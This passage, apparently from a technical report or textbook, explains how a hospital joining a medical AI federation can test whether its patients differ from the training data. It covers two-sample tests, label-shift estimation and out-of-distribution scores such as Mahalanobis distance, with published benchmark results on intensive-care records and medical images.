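$$\theta^{(r+1)}=\alpha\sum_{k=1}^{K}\frac{n_k}{n}\,\theta_k^{(r)}+(1-\alpha)\,\theta_T^{(r)}$$

This check would be hard to run because every hospital would have to be online for each scan H wants to check, and each round would last as long as the slowest hospital takes. When the hospitals' images differ, taking many local steps per round also makes their copies of the model diverge, which could change the number of rounds for reasons unrelated to the new scan.

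The stopping rule would need to change too. Suppose a small hospital holds 10% of the training images and the new scan looks just like them. The classifier could get all of that hospital's images wrong and still reach 90% accuracy overall, so training would stop early and DIsoN would report the scan as unfamiliar. This is the opposite of the error in the laboratory example, where pooling made an unfamiliar patient look average. The federation could require 85% accuracy at every hospital, or separate the scan from each hospital in turn and keep the largest number of rounds. In the second case it would have to calibrate the round counts for each hospital, because a round is roughly one pass through the data and a large hospital takes more training steps per round.

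DIsoN would also need some other protection against memorising a single patient if it were used with Hospital H's pneumonia model, because a CRP value can't be rotated or cropped the way an image can.

Finally, the federation has to decide how many rounds count as too few. Scans from any new hospital may separate in few rounds because of its scanner, even if the clinical model handles them well. The federation could estimate this effect by leaving out each of its own hospitals in turn and treating that hospital's scans as new. For a fair estimate, it would also have to retrain the clinical model without that hospital, because DIsoN starts from the clinical model's features.

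## Testing whether the new hospital's patients differ as a group

Once Hospital H has a reference summary, it can use a two-sample test to check whether a batch of its own patients could plausibly have come from the federation's distribution. The test yields a p-value, which is the probability of a difference at least as large as the observed one if both groups of patients come from the same distribution (the null hypothesis).

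### From a window of patients to a p-value

Before anyone looks at the data, H should choose a window of patients, such as the next 500 adults who arrive with a cough and meet the federation's inclusion criteria. The window should cover the same seasons as the reference, since coughing patients in January differ from those in July at any hospital. Repeated testing also makes false alarms more likely. If H tests a fresh window every week at the 5% level, it has a 93% chance of at least one false alarm in a year, even if nothing has changed.

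H then decides what to compare. Differences in raw variables such as age and CRP are easy to interpret. Images have too many pixels to compare pixel by pixel, so hospitals usually compare representations of them. H can also compare only the model's predicted risks, which reduces each patient to one number but misses any shift that leaves the distribution of predictions unchanged.

Next, H computes a statistic $T$ that grows with the difference between the groups. A permutation test shows how large $T$ becomes by chance. The analyst pools the patients from both groups, shuffles the labels "federation" and "H" at random, recomputes the statistic and repeats this $B$ times. If $T_b$ is the value after shuffle $b$,

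$$p=\frac{1+\#\{b:T_b\ge T\}}{B+1}$$

If 11 of 999 shuffles give a value of at least $T$, the p-value is 0.012. The test doesn't require the data to follow a particular distribution, because under the null hypothesis the true labelling is one of many equally likely ones. The analyst should shuffle whole patients rather than separate visits or images, because otherwise one person with four scans counts as four independent people.

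Shuffling is difficult for H because it needs individual records from both sides. The federation can instead draw many random batches of 500 from its own patients, measure each batch's distance from the reference, and publish the distance that only 5% of batches exceed. In *Shift Happens*, Bhope, Venkateswaran and colleagues (2025) set their alarm thresholds similarly, by resampling participants' representations under the assumption of no shift. They tested the system on simulated participants with ordinary images, and each participant compared its new data with its own earlier data, which an outside hospital can't do.

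### Testing one variable at a time

The Kolmogorov-Smirnov test compares two cumulative distributions. For age, $F_F(t)$ is the share of the federation's patients aged $t$ or younger, and $F_H(t)$ is the same share at H. The statistic is the largest vertical gap between the two curves:

$$D=\sup_t\,\lvert F_F(t)-F_H(t)\rvert$$

With 50,000 patients in the federation and 500 at H, a gap of 6.1 percentage points is significant at the 5% level. H needs only the federation's cumulative curves, and histograms with fine bins approximate these closely.

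When 20 independent variables are each tested at the 0.05 level, the chance of at least one false alarm is 64%. The Bonferroni correction divides the significance level by the number of tests, so each variable must reach $p\le0.05/20=0.0025$. This raises the gap needed to 8.2 points and makes the tests less sensitive, particularly when the variables are correlated and the correction is stricter than necessary. Testing variables one at a time also misses changes in how they relate to each other. For example, CRP can fall with age at H and rise with age in the federation, even though age and CRP each have the same distribution in both.

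### Maximum mean discrepancy

Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) compares whole patient records at once. It needs a kernel $k(x,x')$, a function that scores how similar two patients are. Bhope and colleagues use a common one, $k(x,x')=\exp(-\gamma\lVert x-x'\rVert^2)$, which is 1 for identical patients and approaches 0 as they become more different. The squared discrepancy is

$$\mathrm{MMD}^2=\mathbb{E}[k(x,x')]+\mathbb{E}[k(y,y')]-2\,\mathbb{E}[k(x,y)]$$

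where $x,x'$ are two random patients from the federation and $y,y'$ two from H. The formula adds the average similarity within each group and subtracts twice the average similarity between the groups. If the distributions are the same, all three averages are equal and the result is zero. With this kernel, it is zero only in that case.

In the earlier laboratory example, a new hospital whose values form a single bell curve centred on 1.5 could match the pooled mean and variance exactly, but MMD would still detect the difference. With $\gamma=12.5$, at which values about 0.2 apart count as fairly similar, $\mathrm{MMD}^2$ between that hospital and the federation is 0.078. Two batches of 500 patients from the same distribution would usually give less than 0.005.

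MMD as written compares every patient with every other patient, so it needs the records. Random features avoid this. The federation and H agree on $D$ random vectors $\omega_j$, drawn from a normal distribution with variance $2\gamma$ in each direction, and $D$ random angles $b_j$ between 0 and $2\pi$. Each hospital turns each patient into $D$ numbers,

$$\phi_j(x)=\sqrt{2/D}\,\cos(\omega_j^{\top}x+b_j)$$

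and averages them over its patients. The product $\phi(x)^{\top}\phi(x')$ equals the kernel on average, so

$$\mathrm{MMD}^2\approx\lVert\bar\phi_F-\bar\phi_H\rVert^2$$

With 1,000 random features, the typical error in each kernel value is about 0.03 or less. The federation can compute $\bar\phi_F$ from sums and counts, as it did the pooled mean, and release it once.

Like other summaries, these averages can expose patients at a small hospital. Differential privacy is simpler here than for laboratory values because each cosine is bounded, so the hospital doesn't have to clip extreme values. The noise is still large for small hospitals. With 1,000 features, $\varepsilon=1$ and $\delta=0.01$, the noise would add about 0.077 to $\mathrm{MMD}^2$ for a hospital of 1,000 patients, as much as the difference in the laboratory example. It would add 0.00003 for a federation of 50,000 patients that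 adds the noise once.

### Classifier tests and the membership model

Another approach, described in *Revisiting Classifier Two-Sample Tests* (Lopez-Paz and Oquab, 2016), is to train a classifier to tell the two groups apart. The analyst takes equal numbers of patients from each group, labels the groups 0 and 1, and randomly splits the combined set into a training part and a test part. The analyst then trains the classifier on the first part and measures its accuracy on the second. If the groups come from the same distribution, the classifier can do no better than chance, and the number of correct predictions follows a binomial distribution with probability one half.

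This gives a simple formula for power, the probability that the test detects a real difference. If the classifier's true accuracy is $\tfrac12+\epsilon$ and the test part has $n$ patients,

$$\text{power}\approx\Phi\!\left(\frac{\epsilon\sqrt{n}-\tfrac12\Phi^{-1}(1-\alpha)}{\sqrt{\tfrac14-\epsilon^2}}\right)$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution and $\alpha$ the significance level. For 80% power at the 5% level, an accuracy of 60% needs about 150 test patients, an accuracy of 55% needs about 620, and an accuracy of 51% needs about 15,500. Half of these must come from H, and the training part comes on top.

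*Two-sample test based on Self-Organizing Maps* (2022) points out that the test is unsuitable for small datasets because some patients must be set aside to train the classifier. It also criticises accuracy as a statistic, because counting only right and wrong answers loses power. An alternative is to compare the classifier's average score in the two groups and obtain the p-value by permutation.

Debray, Vergouwe and colleagues (2015) developed a version of this test for a different purpose in *A new framework to enhance the interpretation of external validation studies*. They wanted to check whether a new set of patients was different enough to be a real test of a prediction model. They fitted a "membership model", a logistic regression that predicts whether a patient belongs to the development sample or the new one, and measured the difference by its AUROC. Values near 0.5 mean the samples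 are hard to tell apart.

They tried it on a model for diagnosing deep vein thrombosis (a blood clot in a leg vein). They had developed the model on 1,295 primary-care patients, and its AUROC in that sample was 0.79.

| New sample | Patients | AUROC of membership model | AUROC of clinical model | Calibration intercept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Primary care, first | 791 | 0.56 | 0.76 | −0.52 |
| Primary care, second | 1,028 | 0.71 | 0.82 | −0.05 |
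| Secondary care | 1,756 | 0.68 | 0.85 | 0.64 |

The clinical model had its lowest AUROC in the most similar sample, where it clearly overestimated risk. In the least similar sample, its average calibration was almost perfect. Debray and colleagues attribute the better ranking in the two dissimilar samples to the wider spread of predicted risks, which makes patients easier to rank. The membership model's AUROC measures how different the patients are, but alone it would have been a poor guide to where the clinical model worked.

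The original membership model includes the outcome as well as the predictors, so H can't fit it until outcomes arrive. It can fit a version with predictors only. Debray and colleagues note that the means and covariance of the development sample are enough to estimate the model, although they warn that summaries hide subtle differences. If the variables are normally distributed with the same covariance $\Sigma$ in both groups, the AUROC of the best possible membership model is

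$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{d}{\sqrt2}\right),\qquad d^2=(\mu_H-\mu_F)^{\top}\Sigma^{-1}(\mu_H-\mu_F)$$

In the earlier example, the federation's patients were 62 years old on average and H's were 71. With a standard deviation of 18 years, $d$ is 0.5 and age alone gives an AUROC of 0.64.

For images, H and the federation would have to train the classifier together, much as in DIsoN but with one training run for the whole batch. H's updates would average over hundreds of patients, so they should reveal less about any one patient.

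A classifier test also shows which patients and variables differ most, which can expose a mapping error that H has missed.

### Recovering the outcome rate from model outputs

If H can assume prevalence shift, it can estimate the direction and approximate size of the shift from the model's outputs. Lipton, Wang and Smola (2018), in *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors*, call their method "black box shift estimation" because it uses only the model's outputs and works even when the model is inaccurate or badly calibrated. Epidemiologists had used a similar estimator in the 1960s.

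Suppose the federation's model flags a patient when the predicted risk exceeds some threshold. In the federation it flags 80% of patients with pneumonia and 15% of patients without it. Under prevalence shift, patients with a given outcome look the same everywhere, so these two rates also hold at H. With 10% pneumonia, the federation's model flags $0.1\times80\%+0.9\times15\%=21.5\%$ of patients. At H it flags 28%. The prevalence at H, $\pi_H$, must satisfy

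$$0.28=0.80\,\pi_H+0.15\,(1-\pi_H)\quad\Rightarrow\quad\pi_H=\frac{0.28-0.15}{0.80-0.15}=0.20$$

Pneumonia is therefore twice as common at H, although the share of flagged patients has risen by less than a third.

For several diagnoses, the same calculation becomes a matrix inversion. Let $C$ be the federation's confusion matrix, whose entries are the shares of patients with each combination of predicted and actual outcome, and let $\mu$ hold the shares of each prediction at H. The unknown $w$ holds the ratio of the new frequency to the old one for each outcome:

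$$Cw=\mu:\qquad\begin{pmatrix}0.08&0.135\\0.02&0.765\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}w_1\\w_0\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}0.28\\0.72\end{pmatrix}\quad\Rightarrow\quad w=\begin{pmatrix}2.00\\0.89\end{pmatrix}$$

The first row and column stand for pneumonia. The formula for prevalence shift multiplies every patient's odds by the ratio $w_1/w_0$, which is 2.25.

The estimate becomes less precise as the model gets worse at distinguishing patients with pneumonia from those without. With 500 patients at H, the 95% interval for prevalence runs from about 14% to 26%, even if the federation's two rates are known exactly. If the model flagged 50% of patients with pneumonia and 30% of those without, the denominator would shrink from 0.65 to 0.20 and the interval would run from about 0% to 41%. If it flagged both groups equally often, the matrix would have no inverse and the method would fail.

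This can happen with rare outcomes, when no patient's risk exceeds the threshold. Lipton and colleagues suggest using the predicted risks themselves in that case, an option that *A Unified View of Label Shift Estimation* (2020) calls the soft confusion matrix. The federation then releases the average predicted risk among patients with the outcome and among those without it, and H uses these averages in place of 0.80 and 0.15.

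The larger danger is that the assumption is wrong. Suppose H's prevalence is 20%, but early antibiotics make pneumonia milder, so the model flags only 60% of cases. It would flag 24% of all patients, and the formula would put the prevalence at 14%. Or suppose the prevalence is still 10%, but H's patients without pneumonia are frailer and the model flags 25% of them. The formula would put the prevalence at 24%. Neither estimate looks suspicious. A negative estimate can be a sign that the assumption is wrong, but it can also come from sampling error when the outcome is rare.

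Lipton and colleagues propose a check that a federation could adapt. The federation would release the average random features separately for patients with and without pneumonia, $\bar\phi_1$ and $\bar\phi_0$. H then computes the average expected under prevalence shift, $0.2\,\bar\phi_1+0.8\,\bar\phi_0$, and measures how far it is from H's actual average. If the distance is larger than sampling error can explain, prevalence shift alone does not account for the difference, and H should not trust the estimate.

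The model's outputs can also be used just to detect a shift. Under prevalence shift, if the confusion matrix is invertible, the distribution of predictions changes if and only if the prevalence does. When Lipton and colleagues removed half the images of one handwritten digit from the training and validation data, a Kolmogorov-Smirnov test on the model's outputs detected the change more often than an MMD-type test on the images.

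### Sample sizes in retinal images

Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton (2018), in *Failing Loudly*, also found that tests based on a trained classifier's outputs did best over a range of artificial shifts. Koch, Baumgartner and Berens (2024), in *Distribution shift detection for the postmarket surveillance of medical AI algorithms*, instead favoured classifier two-sample tests, which train a classifier to separate the groups. They used 130,486 retinal images from 31,805 patients in California and trained a model to grade diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease caused by diabetes. At the 5% level, they compared the classifier test with MMD using a kernel learned by a neural network, and with Bonferroni-corrected Kolmogorov-Smirnov tests on the grading model's outputs.

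To create each shift, they compared a sample of the full dataset with a sample from a single subgroup, such as patients with other eye diseases. The classifier test was the best overall. With 1,000 training images, it detected the shifts in these shares of repeated trials:

| Subgroup | 10 test images | 50 | 100 | 500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patients with other eye diseases | 36% | 97% | 100% | 100% |
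| Lower image quality | 14% | 47% | 81% | 100% |
| A single ethnicity | 39% | 72% | 84% | 93% |
| Women only | 6% | 4% | 8% | 4% |

The rates for women are what we would expect by chance. With 30,000 training images and 500 test images, the classifier test reached 79%, and the other two tests never succeeded. By contrast, detecting images too poor to interpret, which were absent from the reference, took only 100 training and 50 test images from each side.

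When Koch and colleagues replaced the classifier's 50-layer network with a shallow one, detection of lower image quality fell from 100% to 18% with 500 test images. The Kolmogorov-Smirnov tests on outputs were weaker for most shifts, but matched the classifier test for other eye diseases, which plausibly change the grading model's predictions. They also need no training images from the new hospital, which may matter more to a small hospital than the loss of power.

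H will probably need larger samples than these. Only about 10% of the reference images came from patients with other eye diseases, compared with all of those in the shifted group, and two real hospitals will rarely differ that much. When Koch and colleagues made the quality shift milder, all three tests detected it less often. They also stress that a detected shift need not worsen performance. The grading model's sensitivity was 66% for both women and men, so a shift in the ratio of women to men, which took the most images to detect, would not have changed the model's overall sensitivity.

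A newer study, *Unsupervised Characterization of Temporal Dataset Shifts as an Early Indicator* (Fernández-Narro, Ferri and colleagues, 2025), compares hospital records within one hospital over time. The researchers divided the records of more than 40,000 patients at a Boston hospital into yearly batches from 2008 to 2019 and measured the distances between them. The years fell into two clusters, before and after the hospital changed to a new edition of its diagnosis codes. Mapping both editions to common groups of codes beforehand did not remove the difference. Models that predict death in hospital also performed worse across that boundary. With only 12 yearly batches and one major change, the study can't show that such distances predict performance in general, and it doesn't measure how much records usually differ between hospitals.

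### Why every large hospital differs significantly

A significant p-value only means the difference is unlikely to be exactly zero. No two hospitals have exactly the same patients, so any reasonable test will find a significant difference if the samples are large enough. Suppose the federation's patients average 62.0 years and H's 62.5, with a standard deviation of 18 years in both. With 1,000 patients on each side, the difference is far from significant. With 10,000 the p-value is 0.05, and with 50,000 it is about 0.00001. The difference is still half a year, and a membership model based on age would have an AUROC of 0.51.

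Small hospitals have the opposite problem. If H tests only 60 patients and their average age is 66, the p-value against a very large federation is about 0.09. H would pass even though its difference is eight times as large as the one that made the big hospital fail. A rule that blocks the model after a significant test would therefore be more likely to block it at hospitals with more data, for the same difference in patients.

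The first sample in the thrombosis study shows the same problem. The membership model's AUROC was 0.56, with a 95% interval from 0.54 to 0.59. The interval excludes 0.5, so the difference was statistically significant, but Debray and colleagues still called the samples largely the same. They had to judge how much difference is normal, which can't be determined from a p-value.

### The distances between training hospitals

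The federation can partly test whether the patients at the new hospital, H, differ as a group by measuring how much its own hospitals differ. It holds out each hospital in turn, measures that hospital's distance from the rest, and compares H's distance with these. If it has kept each hospital's counts and sums, it can subtract the held-out hospital's totals from the pooled totals without further access to records. The batches should be about the same size as H's, because small batches give noisier distances and a membership model fitted to few patients can overfit.

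Suppose a federation of five hospitals obtains these AUROCs for membership models:

| Hospital held out | A | B | C | D | E | H |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUROC against the rest | 0.57 | 0.60 | 0.61 | 0.64 | 0.72 | 0.69 |

Even with a moderate number of patients, a significance test would find that H's patients differ from the training patients, but H is less unusual than hospital E. This doesn't show that the model will work at H, because the model was trained on E's patients and not on H's. To learn how the model performs at a new hospital as unusual as E, the federation would have to retrain it without E and test it on E's patients.

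The ranking gives a crude test. If all six hospitals were random draws from one population of hospitals, each would be equally likely to have the largest distance. H would then rank first with probability $1/(K+1)$, where $K$ is the number of training hospitals. This is 17% for five hospitals and 9% for ten. Even if H had an AUROC of 0.99, the rank test could not reach the usual 5% level with fewer than 19 training hospitals, or the 1% level with fewer than 99. The calculation is exact only if H's patients are also included in "the rest" when the federation holds out each training hospital.

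A small distance is not conclusive either. The largest of five distances will on average exceed the distances of 83% of hospitals in such a population, but one time in 20 it will exceed those of 55% or fewer. With ten hospitals, the 55% rises to 74%. H can fall inside the federation's range only because one training hospital was unusual.

Scores that use the size of the distance seem more useful. In *Detecting Atypical Clients in Federated Learning via Representation-Level Divergence*, Pérez-Corral, Mestre and colleagues (2026) subtract the median of all participants' distances from each participant's distance, then divide by the median absolute deviation, which measures how much the distances typically differ from their median. In tests with ten simulated participants and ordinary images, the one participant whose images they had corrupted consistently had the highest score. Their distance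 measures how local training changes the network, but the same score works for any distance.

In the example, the training hospitals' median is 0.61 and the median absolute deviation is 0.03, so H scores $(0.69-0.61)/0.03=2.7$. If hospital A had an AUROC of 0.60 instead of 0.57, the median absolute deviation would fall to 0.01 and H's score would rise to 8, even though H had not changed. Five hospitals are too few to establish a normal spread.

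The federation can't fix this by splitting each hospital into wards or years and counting each as a separate hospital. Two years at the same hospital share doctors, machines and a local population, so the distances between them would usually be too small, and nearly every outside hospital would look extreme. It is also doubtful here that the hospitals come from a common population of hospitals. If H, a district hospital, is more distant than all five university hospitals, that may well be simply because the federation has never included a district hospital.

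## Scoring single patients for unfamiliarity

A group test can show Hospital H that its patients differ from the federation's, but a doctor looking at one patient's predicted risk needs to know whether the model was trained on similar patients. An out-of-distribution score quantifies this. Here a higher score means the patient is less like those in the training data.

### Mahalanobis distance

The simplest check tests whether each value is within its usual range, but this misses odd combinations. Suppose temperature and CRP have a correlation of 0.8 in the federation, and H expresses both in standard deviations from the federation's mean. A patient at (2, 2) has a high fever and a high CRP, which usually go together. A patient at (2, −2) has the same fever with a very low CRP. Taken separately, the values are equally extreme in both patients, but the second combination is much rarer.

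The Mahalanobis distance takes the correlation into account. Its square is

$$d^2(x)=(x-\mu)^{\top}\Sigma^{-1}(x-\mu)$$

where $\mu$ and $\Sigma$ are the federation's mean and covariance. For two standardised variables with correlation $\rho$, this becomes

$$d^2=\frac{x_1^2+x_2^2-2\rho x_1x_2}{1-\rho^2}$$

The patient at (2, 2) scores $(4+4-6.4)/0.36=4.4$, and the patient at (2, −2) scores $(4+4+6.4)/0.36=40$. If the values follow a normal distribution, 95% of the federation's patients score below 5.99, so a threshold of 5.99 flags only the second patient.

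H can compute this score from the reference summary alone. It works badly when the training patients form separate clusters, as in the earlier two-hospital laboratory example. Skewed variables such as CRP also distort it, and taking their logarithms first usually helps.

For images, H applies the same formula to the representation $z$. The usual version measures the distance to the mean of each outcome class and keeps the smallest:

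$$s(x)=\min_c\,(z-\mu_c)^{\top}\Sigma^{-1}(z-\mu_c)$$

The federation then has to release one mean per class and a shared covariance, and recalculate them whenever it retrains the model. A representation also omits any information the model learned to discard, so a patient can be very unusual in a way that doesn't affect the score.

### Density models

For a Gaussian mixture of $M$ bell curves, the score is the negative logarithm of the density:

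$$s(x)=-\log p(x),\qquad p(x)=\sum_{m=1}^{M}\pi_m\,\mathcal N(x;\mu_m,\Sigma_m)$$

A normalising flow is more flexible than a mixture. It is a neural network $g$ that reshapes the training data into a standard normal distribution and can be run backwards. The density of a patient is the normal density at $g(x)$, corrected for how much $g$ stretches or squeezes the space around $x$:

$$\log p(x)=\log\mathcal N(g(x);0,I)+\log\left|\det\frac{\partial g}{\partial x}\right|$$

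H can't build either model from a mean and covariance. The federation has to train the model jointly and release it, as with the score network in FOOGD.

Density is an awkward measure of familiarity because it depends on the scale of measurement. If the natural logarithm of CRP in mg/L is normal with mean $\ln 20$ and standard deviation 1, the density is highest at 20 mg/L on the logarithmic scale but at 7.4 mg/L on the original scale. Changing the scale therefore changes how patients rank for familiarity, even though the patients are the same.

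The other problem is that, with many variables, a record can be unusual because it is too close to the mean. For 100 independent, normally distributed variables, 95% of patients have a squared distance from the mean between 74 and 130. A patient who is exactly average on all 100 has a distance of zero and the highest possible density, but almost no patient is like that. H could receive such a record if a faulty export lost the measurements and the software filled every gap with the mean, so H should also investigate suspiciously low scores.

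### Reconstruction error

An autoencoder is a network that compresses a patient's record into a few numbers and tries to rebuild the record from them. Familiar patients should be easy to rebuild, so the score is the error:

$$s(x)=\lVert x-\hat x\rVert^2$$

where $\hat x$ is the rebuilt record. Principal component analysis (PCA) does the same with straight lines. It keeps the few directions in which the data vary most and discards the rest. These directions come from the covariance matrix, so H can run PCA from a reference summary, whereas an autoencoder needs federated training.

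In the example with temperature and CRP, PCA with one component keeps the diagonal on which both values rise together. It rebuilds the patient at (2, −2) as (0, 0), with a squared error of 8, and rebuilds the patient at (2, 2) perfectly. But it also perfectly rebuilds an impossible patient at (10, 10), whose squared Mahalanobis distance is 111. Probabilistic PCA avoids this by fitting a simplified bell curve, so its score also counts distance along the directions it keeps.

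### Nearest neighbours

A nearest-neighbour score makes no assumption about the shape of the data. It is the distance from the patient to the $k$-th closest training patient:

$$s(x)=\lVert z-z_{(k)}\rVert$$

The local outlier factor refines this by comparing the density of data around the patient with the density around the patient's neighbours, so a patient isn't scored as unfamiliar merely for being in a sparse but normal region. Both scores are less reliable when many variables are irrelevant, because random differences in those variables obscure differences in the few that matter.

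These scores need the training records, or at least their representations. A federation could still offer a nearest-neighbour service. H would send the patient's representation, and each hospital would return its $k$ smallest distances. The $k$-th smallest of all the returned distances is the same as if the data were pooled. This takes one exchange per patient, whereas DIsoN takes many rounds of training. But anyone who can submit many invented patients can use the returned distances to gradually locate a real record, much as repeated covariance queries exposed body-mass-index values in DataSHIELD.

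### The model's own confidence

Several scores need only the clinical model itself. The oldest is based on the maximum softmax probability, the probability that the model gives to its preferred class:

$$s(x)=-\max_c\,p(y=c\mid x)$$

A model can be highly confident about an unfamiliar patient, because confidence measures the distance from the model's decision boundary, and training data may be plentiful near the boundary and absent far from it. Suppose a simple model calculates the log odds of pneumonia as $-3+0.02\times\text{CRP}$. A patient with a CRP of 100 has a predicted risk of 27%, so the model is 73% confident that there is no pneumonia. If somebody types 1,000 by mistake, the log odds become 17 and the model is almost perfectly confident that there is pneumonia. If low confidence is taken as a sign of unfamiliarity, the patient who looks least familiar has a CRP of 150, where the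 predicted risk is 50%, however common that value may be.

The energy score uses the raw outputs $f_c(x)$ before the model turns them into probabilities:

$$E(x)=-T\log\sum_c e^{f_c(x)/T}$$

where $T$ is a constant, often 1. The overall size of the outputs can carry information that the probabilities lose. But many models with a yes/no outcome have only one output, which amounts to fixing the other at zero. With $T=1$ the energy is then $\log(1-\hat p)$, where $\hat p$ is the predicted risk. The score simply ranks patients by risk and treats the lowest-risk patients as the least familiar.

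Ensemble disagreement compares the predicted risks $p_1,\dots,p_K$ of $K$ separately trained models:

$$s(x)=\sqrt{\frac1K\sum_{k=1}^{K}(p_k-\bar p)^2}$$

The federation has to train and release all $K$ models. Disagreement is useful where the models' decision boundaries differ, but far from the training data the models often extrapolate in the same direction and give the same wrong answer.

| Score | What H needs besides the clinical model |
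|---|---|
| Mahalanobis distance, PCA | Means and covariances from the reference summary |
| Gaussian mixture, flow, autoencoder | A second model trained by the federation |
| Nearest neighbour, local outlier factor | Training records or a query service |
| Maximum softmax, energy | Nothing |
| Ensemble disagreement | Several clinical models |

In every case H also needs a threshold, which it can't work out from the model's weights.

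### Results on intensive-care records

Ulmer, Meijerink and Cinà (2020) showed in *Trust Issues* that confidence scores can fail to identify unfamiliar patient records. They trained models to predict death in hospital from the first 48 hours of intensive care, using MIMIC-III (a database from one Boston hospital) and eICU (a database from many American hospitals). When they multiplied one randomly chosen feature by up to 10,000, most of the models became more confident, and detection of the altered records fell well below chance. Probabilistic PCA and an autoencoder detected these records much better.

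Azizmalayeri, Abu-Hanna and Ciná (2023) later ran a larger benchmark in *Unmasking the Chameleons*, comparing 24 detectors on 54,826 patients from eICU and 18,180 from MIMIC-IV, a newer version of the Boston database. The table gives AUROC in per cent for separating familiar from unfamiliar records. The last four rows use a ResNet, a neural network with connections that skip layers.

| Detector | Trained on eICU, tested on MIMIC-IV | Trained on MIMIC-IV, tested on eICU | One eICU value × 10 | One eICU value × 1,000 | eICU patients outside the training age group |
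|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autoencoder | 96.5 | 99.8 | 80.5 | 90.0 | 50.0 |
| Normalising flow | 100.0 | 87.4 | 70.2 | 87.7 | 49.7 |
| Local outlier factor | 96.5 | 99.2 | 84.4 | 90.5 | 49.5 |
| Mahalanobis | 96.9 | 99.7 | 74.4 | 91.3 | 51.6 |
| Nearest neighbour | 91.2 | 93.0 | 69.5 | 87.9 | 50.1 |
| Maximum softmax | 63.6 | 19.5 | 49.4 | 16.8 | 47.1 |
| Energy | 64.4 | 38.5 | 49.0 | 18.5 | 46.8 |

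The better detectors separated the two databases almost perfectly but were worse at detecting a record in which one value was ten times too large. Even when the value was multiplied by 1,000, they reached only about 90%, presumably because multiplying a value close to zero barely changes it.

The near-perfect separation of the databases is less encouraging for H than it looks. Azizmalayeri and colleagues prepared each database with different software, and their features included the number of times staff or monitors recorded each measurement, so a detector could have told the databases apart by how measurements were recorded rather than by how ill the patients were. Ulmer and colleagues found that their two databases hardly overlapped when plotted together, although their mortality models transferred well from one to the other. Neither study held out individual hospitals within eICU, which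 would have been closer to H's situation.

In the age column, the familiar patients were over 70 and the unfamiliar ones were younger. Age alone would separate these groups perfectly because it defined them, but scores based on the whole record did no better than chance. Results for women and men were similar. Detectors did somewhat better when the training patients came from a cardiac intensive care unit and the test patients from other units. A type of autoencoder scored highest, at 79.7%. The normalising flow scored only 31.8%, so it rated patients from other units as more typical than those it had trained on. Its perfect score at identifying MIMIC-IV is therefore a weak reason to recommend it.

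The scores also depend on the type of clinical model. With a transformer, a network that compares the inputs with one another, maximum softmax reached 71.3% on eICU values multiplied by 1,000, against 16.8% with the ResNet. But in a two-variable example, Azizmalayeri and colleagues found that the transformer also became more confident far from its data in some directions. On real records, distance-based scores from the ResNet often beat those from the transformer, even though the transformer predicted death more accurately.

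For a model of patient records, a Mahalanobis score is a sensible first choice because H can compute it from a summary and it performed well in these tests. The tests give little reason to trust any score to detect subtle differences. In MIMIC-III, Ulmer and colleagues left emergency admissions out of the training data and found that the detectors barely detected them, even though the mortality models ranked these patients by risk much less accurately than patients in general (AUROC of 0.71 to 0.74, against about 0.85).

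### Results on medical images

*OpenMIBOOD* (Gutbrod, Rauber and colleagues, 2025) tested 24 detectors on three image classifiers, which recognised dividing cells on tissue slides, instruments in gallbladder surgery and Alzheimer's disease on brain MRI. The unfamiliar images ranged from the same kind of image taken on another scanner to images of different organs. On the moderately unfamiliar sets, the average AUROC was 78.6% for the Mahalanobis distance, 71.6% for nearest neighbours, 53.2% for maximum softmax and 48.8% for energy.

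Two other strong methods, Residual and ViM, averaged 79.8% and 80.7%. Residual measures how much of a representation lies in directions where the training images hardly vary, which is the same as PCA reconstruction error. ViM combines this with the energy score. Both rely mainly on the covariance of the representations, so the federation would need to release fairly little for an outside hospital to run them.

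Confidence failed here for the same reason as on patient records. The surgical model was on average 79% confident when it recognised a grasper in familiar operations, but 94% confident on the images it labelled as graspers in robotic kidney operations on pigs. On the brain scans, maximum softmax and two more elaborate confidence scores had identical AUROCs, because with two classes they all rank patients in the same order.

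Results on everyday photographs predicted these rankings poorly. A confidence-based method called SCALE had the best average on the harder photograph sets, at 81.4%, but averaged only 59.7% on the medical sets. The Mahalanobis distance averaged 55.4% on the same photograph sets and 78.6% on the medical ones. FOOGD was tested only on everyday pictures, so its results may not hold for medical images.

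The method with the highest average, 96.1%, calculates a Mahalanobis distance at every layer of the network instead of only the last. A comparison of scanner changes with a change in the tissue itself shows what this adds (AUROC in per cent):

| Detector | Slides, second scanner | Slides, third scanner | Slides, same scanner but another cell type | MRI, another scanner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mahalanobis, all layers | 98.6 | 99.8 | 71.5 | 100.0 |
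| Mahalanobis, last layer | 56.9 | 60.3 | 63.7 | 92.6 |
| ViM | 59.0 | 60.5 | 62.0 | 97.6 |
| Nearest neighbour | 56.7 | 59.2 | 63.3 | 97.6 |
| Maximum softmax | 51.7 | 55.0 | 60.2 | 54.5 |

Early layers encode colours and edges, which change with the scanner. Later layers encode the features the classifier uses for its task and may discard much of the scanner's effect. The all-layer method therefore detects a new scanner almost perfectly but does much less well when only the tissue changes. Gutbrod and colleagues also set its layer weights using examples of unfamiliar images, which H wouldn't have. The federation could instead release separate summaries for an early and a late layer, so that H can see whether texture or content makes a scan look strange.

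Researchers disagree about whether H should flag a new scanner at all. According to *The Invisible Gorilla Effect in Out-of-distribution Detection* (2026), some think that models should be trained to handle every covariate shift and that detectors should flag only new classes. The paper argues against this view because hospitals can't collect training images of every possible artefact, and some artefacts make a prediction unreliable even when the disease is familiar. That seems right for clinical use, although it means that a detector's AUROC depends partly on which harmless changes researchers chose to count as unfamiliar.

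Survival models are also difficult to score for confidence because they predict risk over time rather than a single class. *CURE-OOD* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) used CT scans from 2,366 people with head and neck cancer, and held out scans with different pixel spacing, exposure time, slice thickness or tube current. Averaged over the four settings, energy had an AUROC of 41%, and repeatedly running the model with random parts switched off had an AUROC of 47%. Survival predictions were generally less accurate on the shifted scans, so these detectors tended to miss scans that needed a warning.

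Zhao and colleagues propose a score called HazardDev, which adds up the differences between a patient's predicted hazard and the average training hazard over time:

$$s(x)=\sum_{i=1}^{m}\left(h(t_i\mid x)-\bar h(t_i)\right)$$

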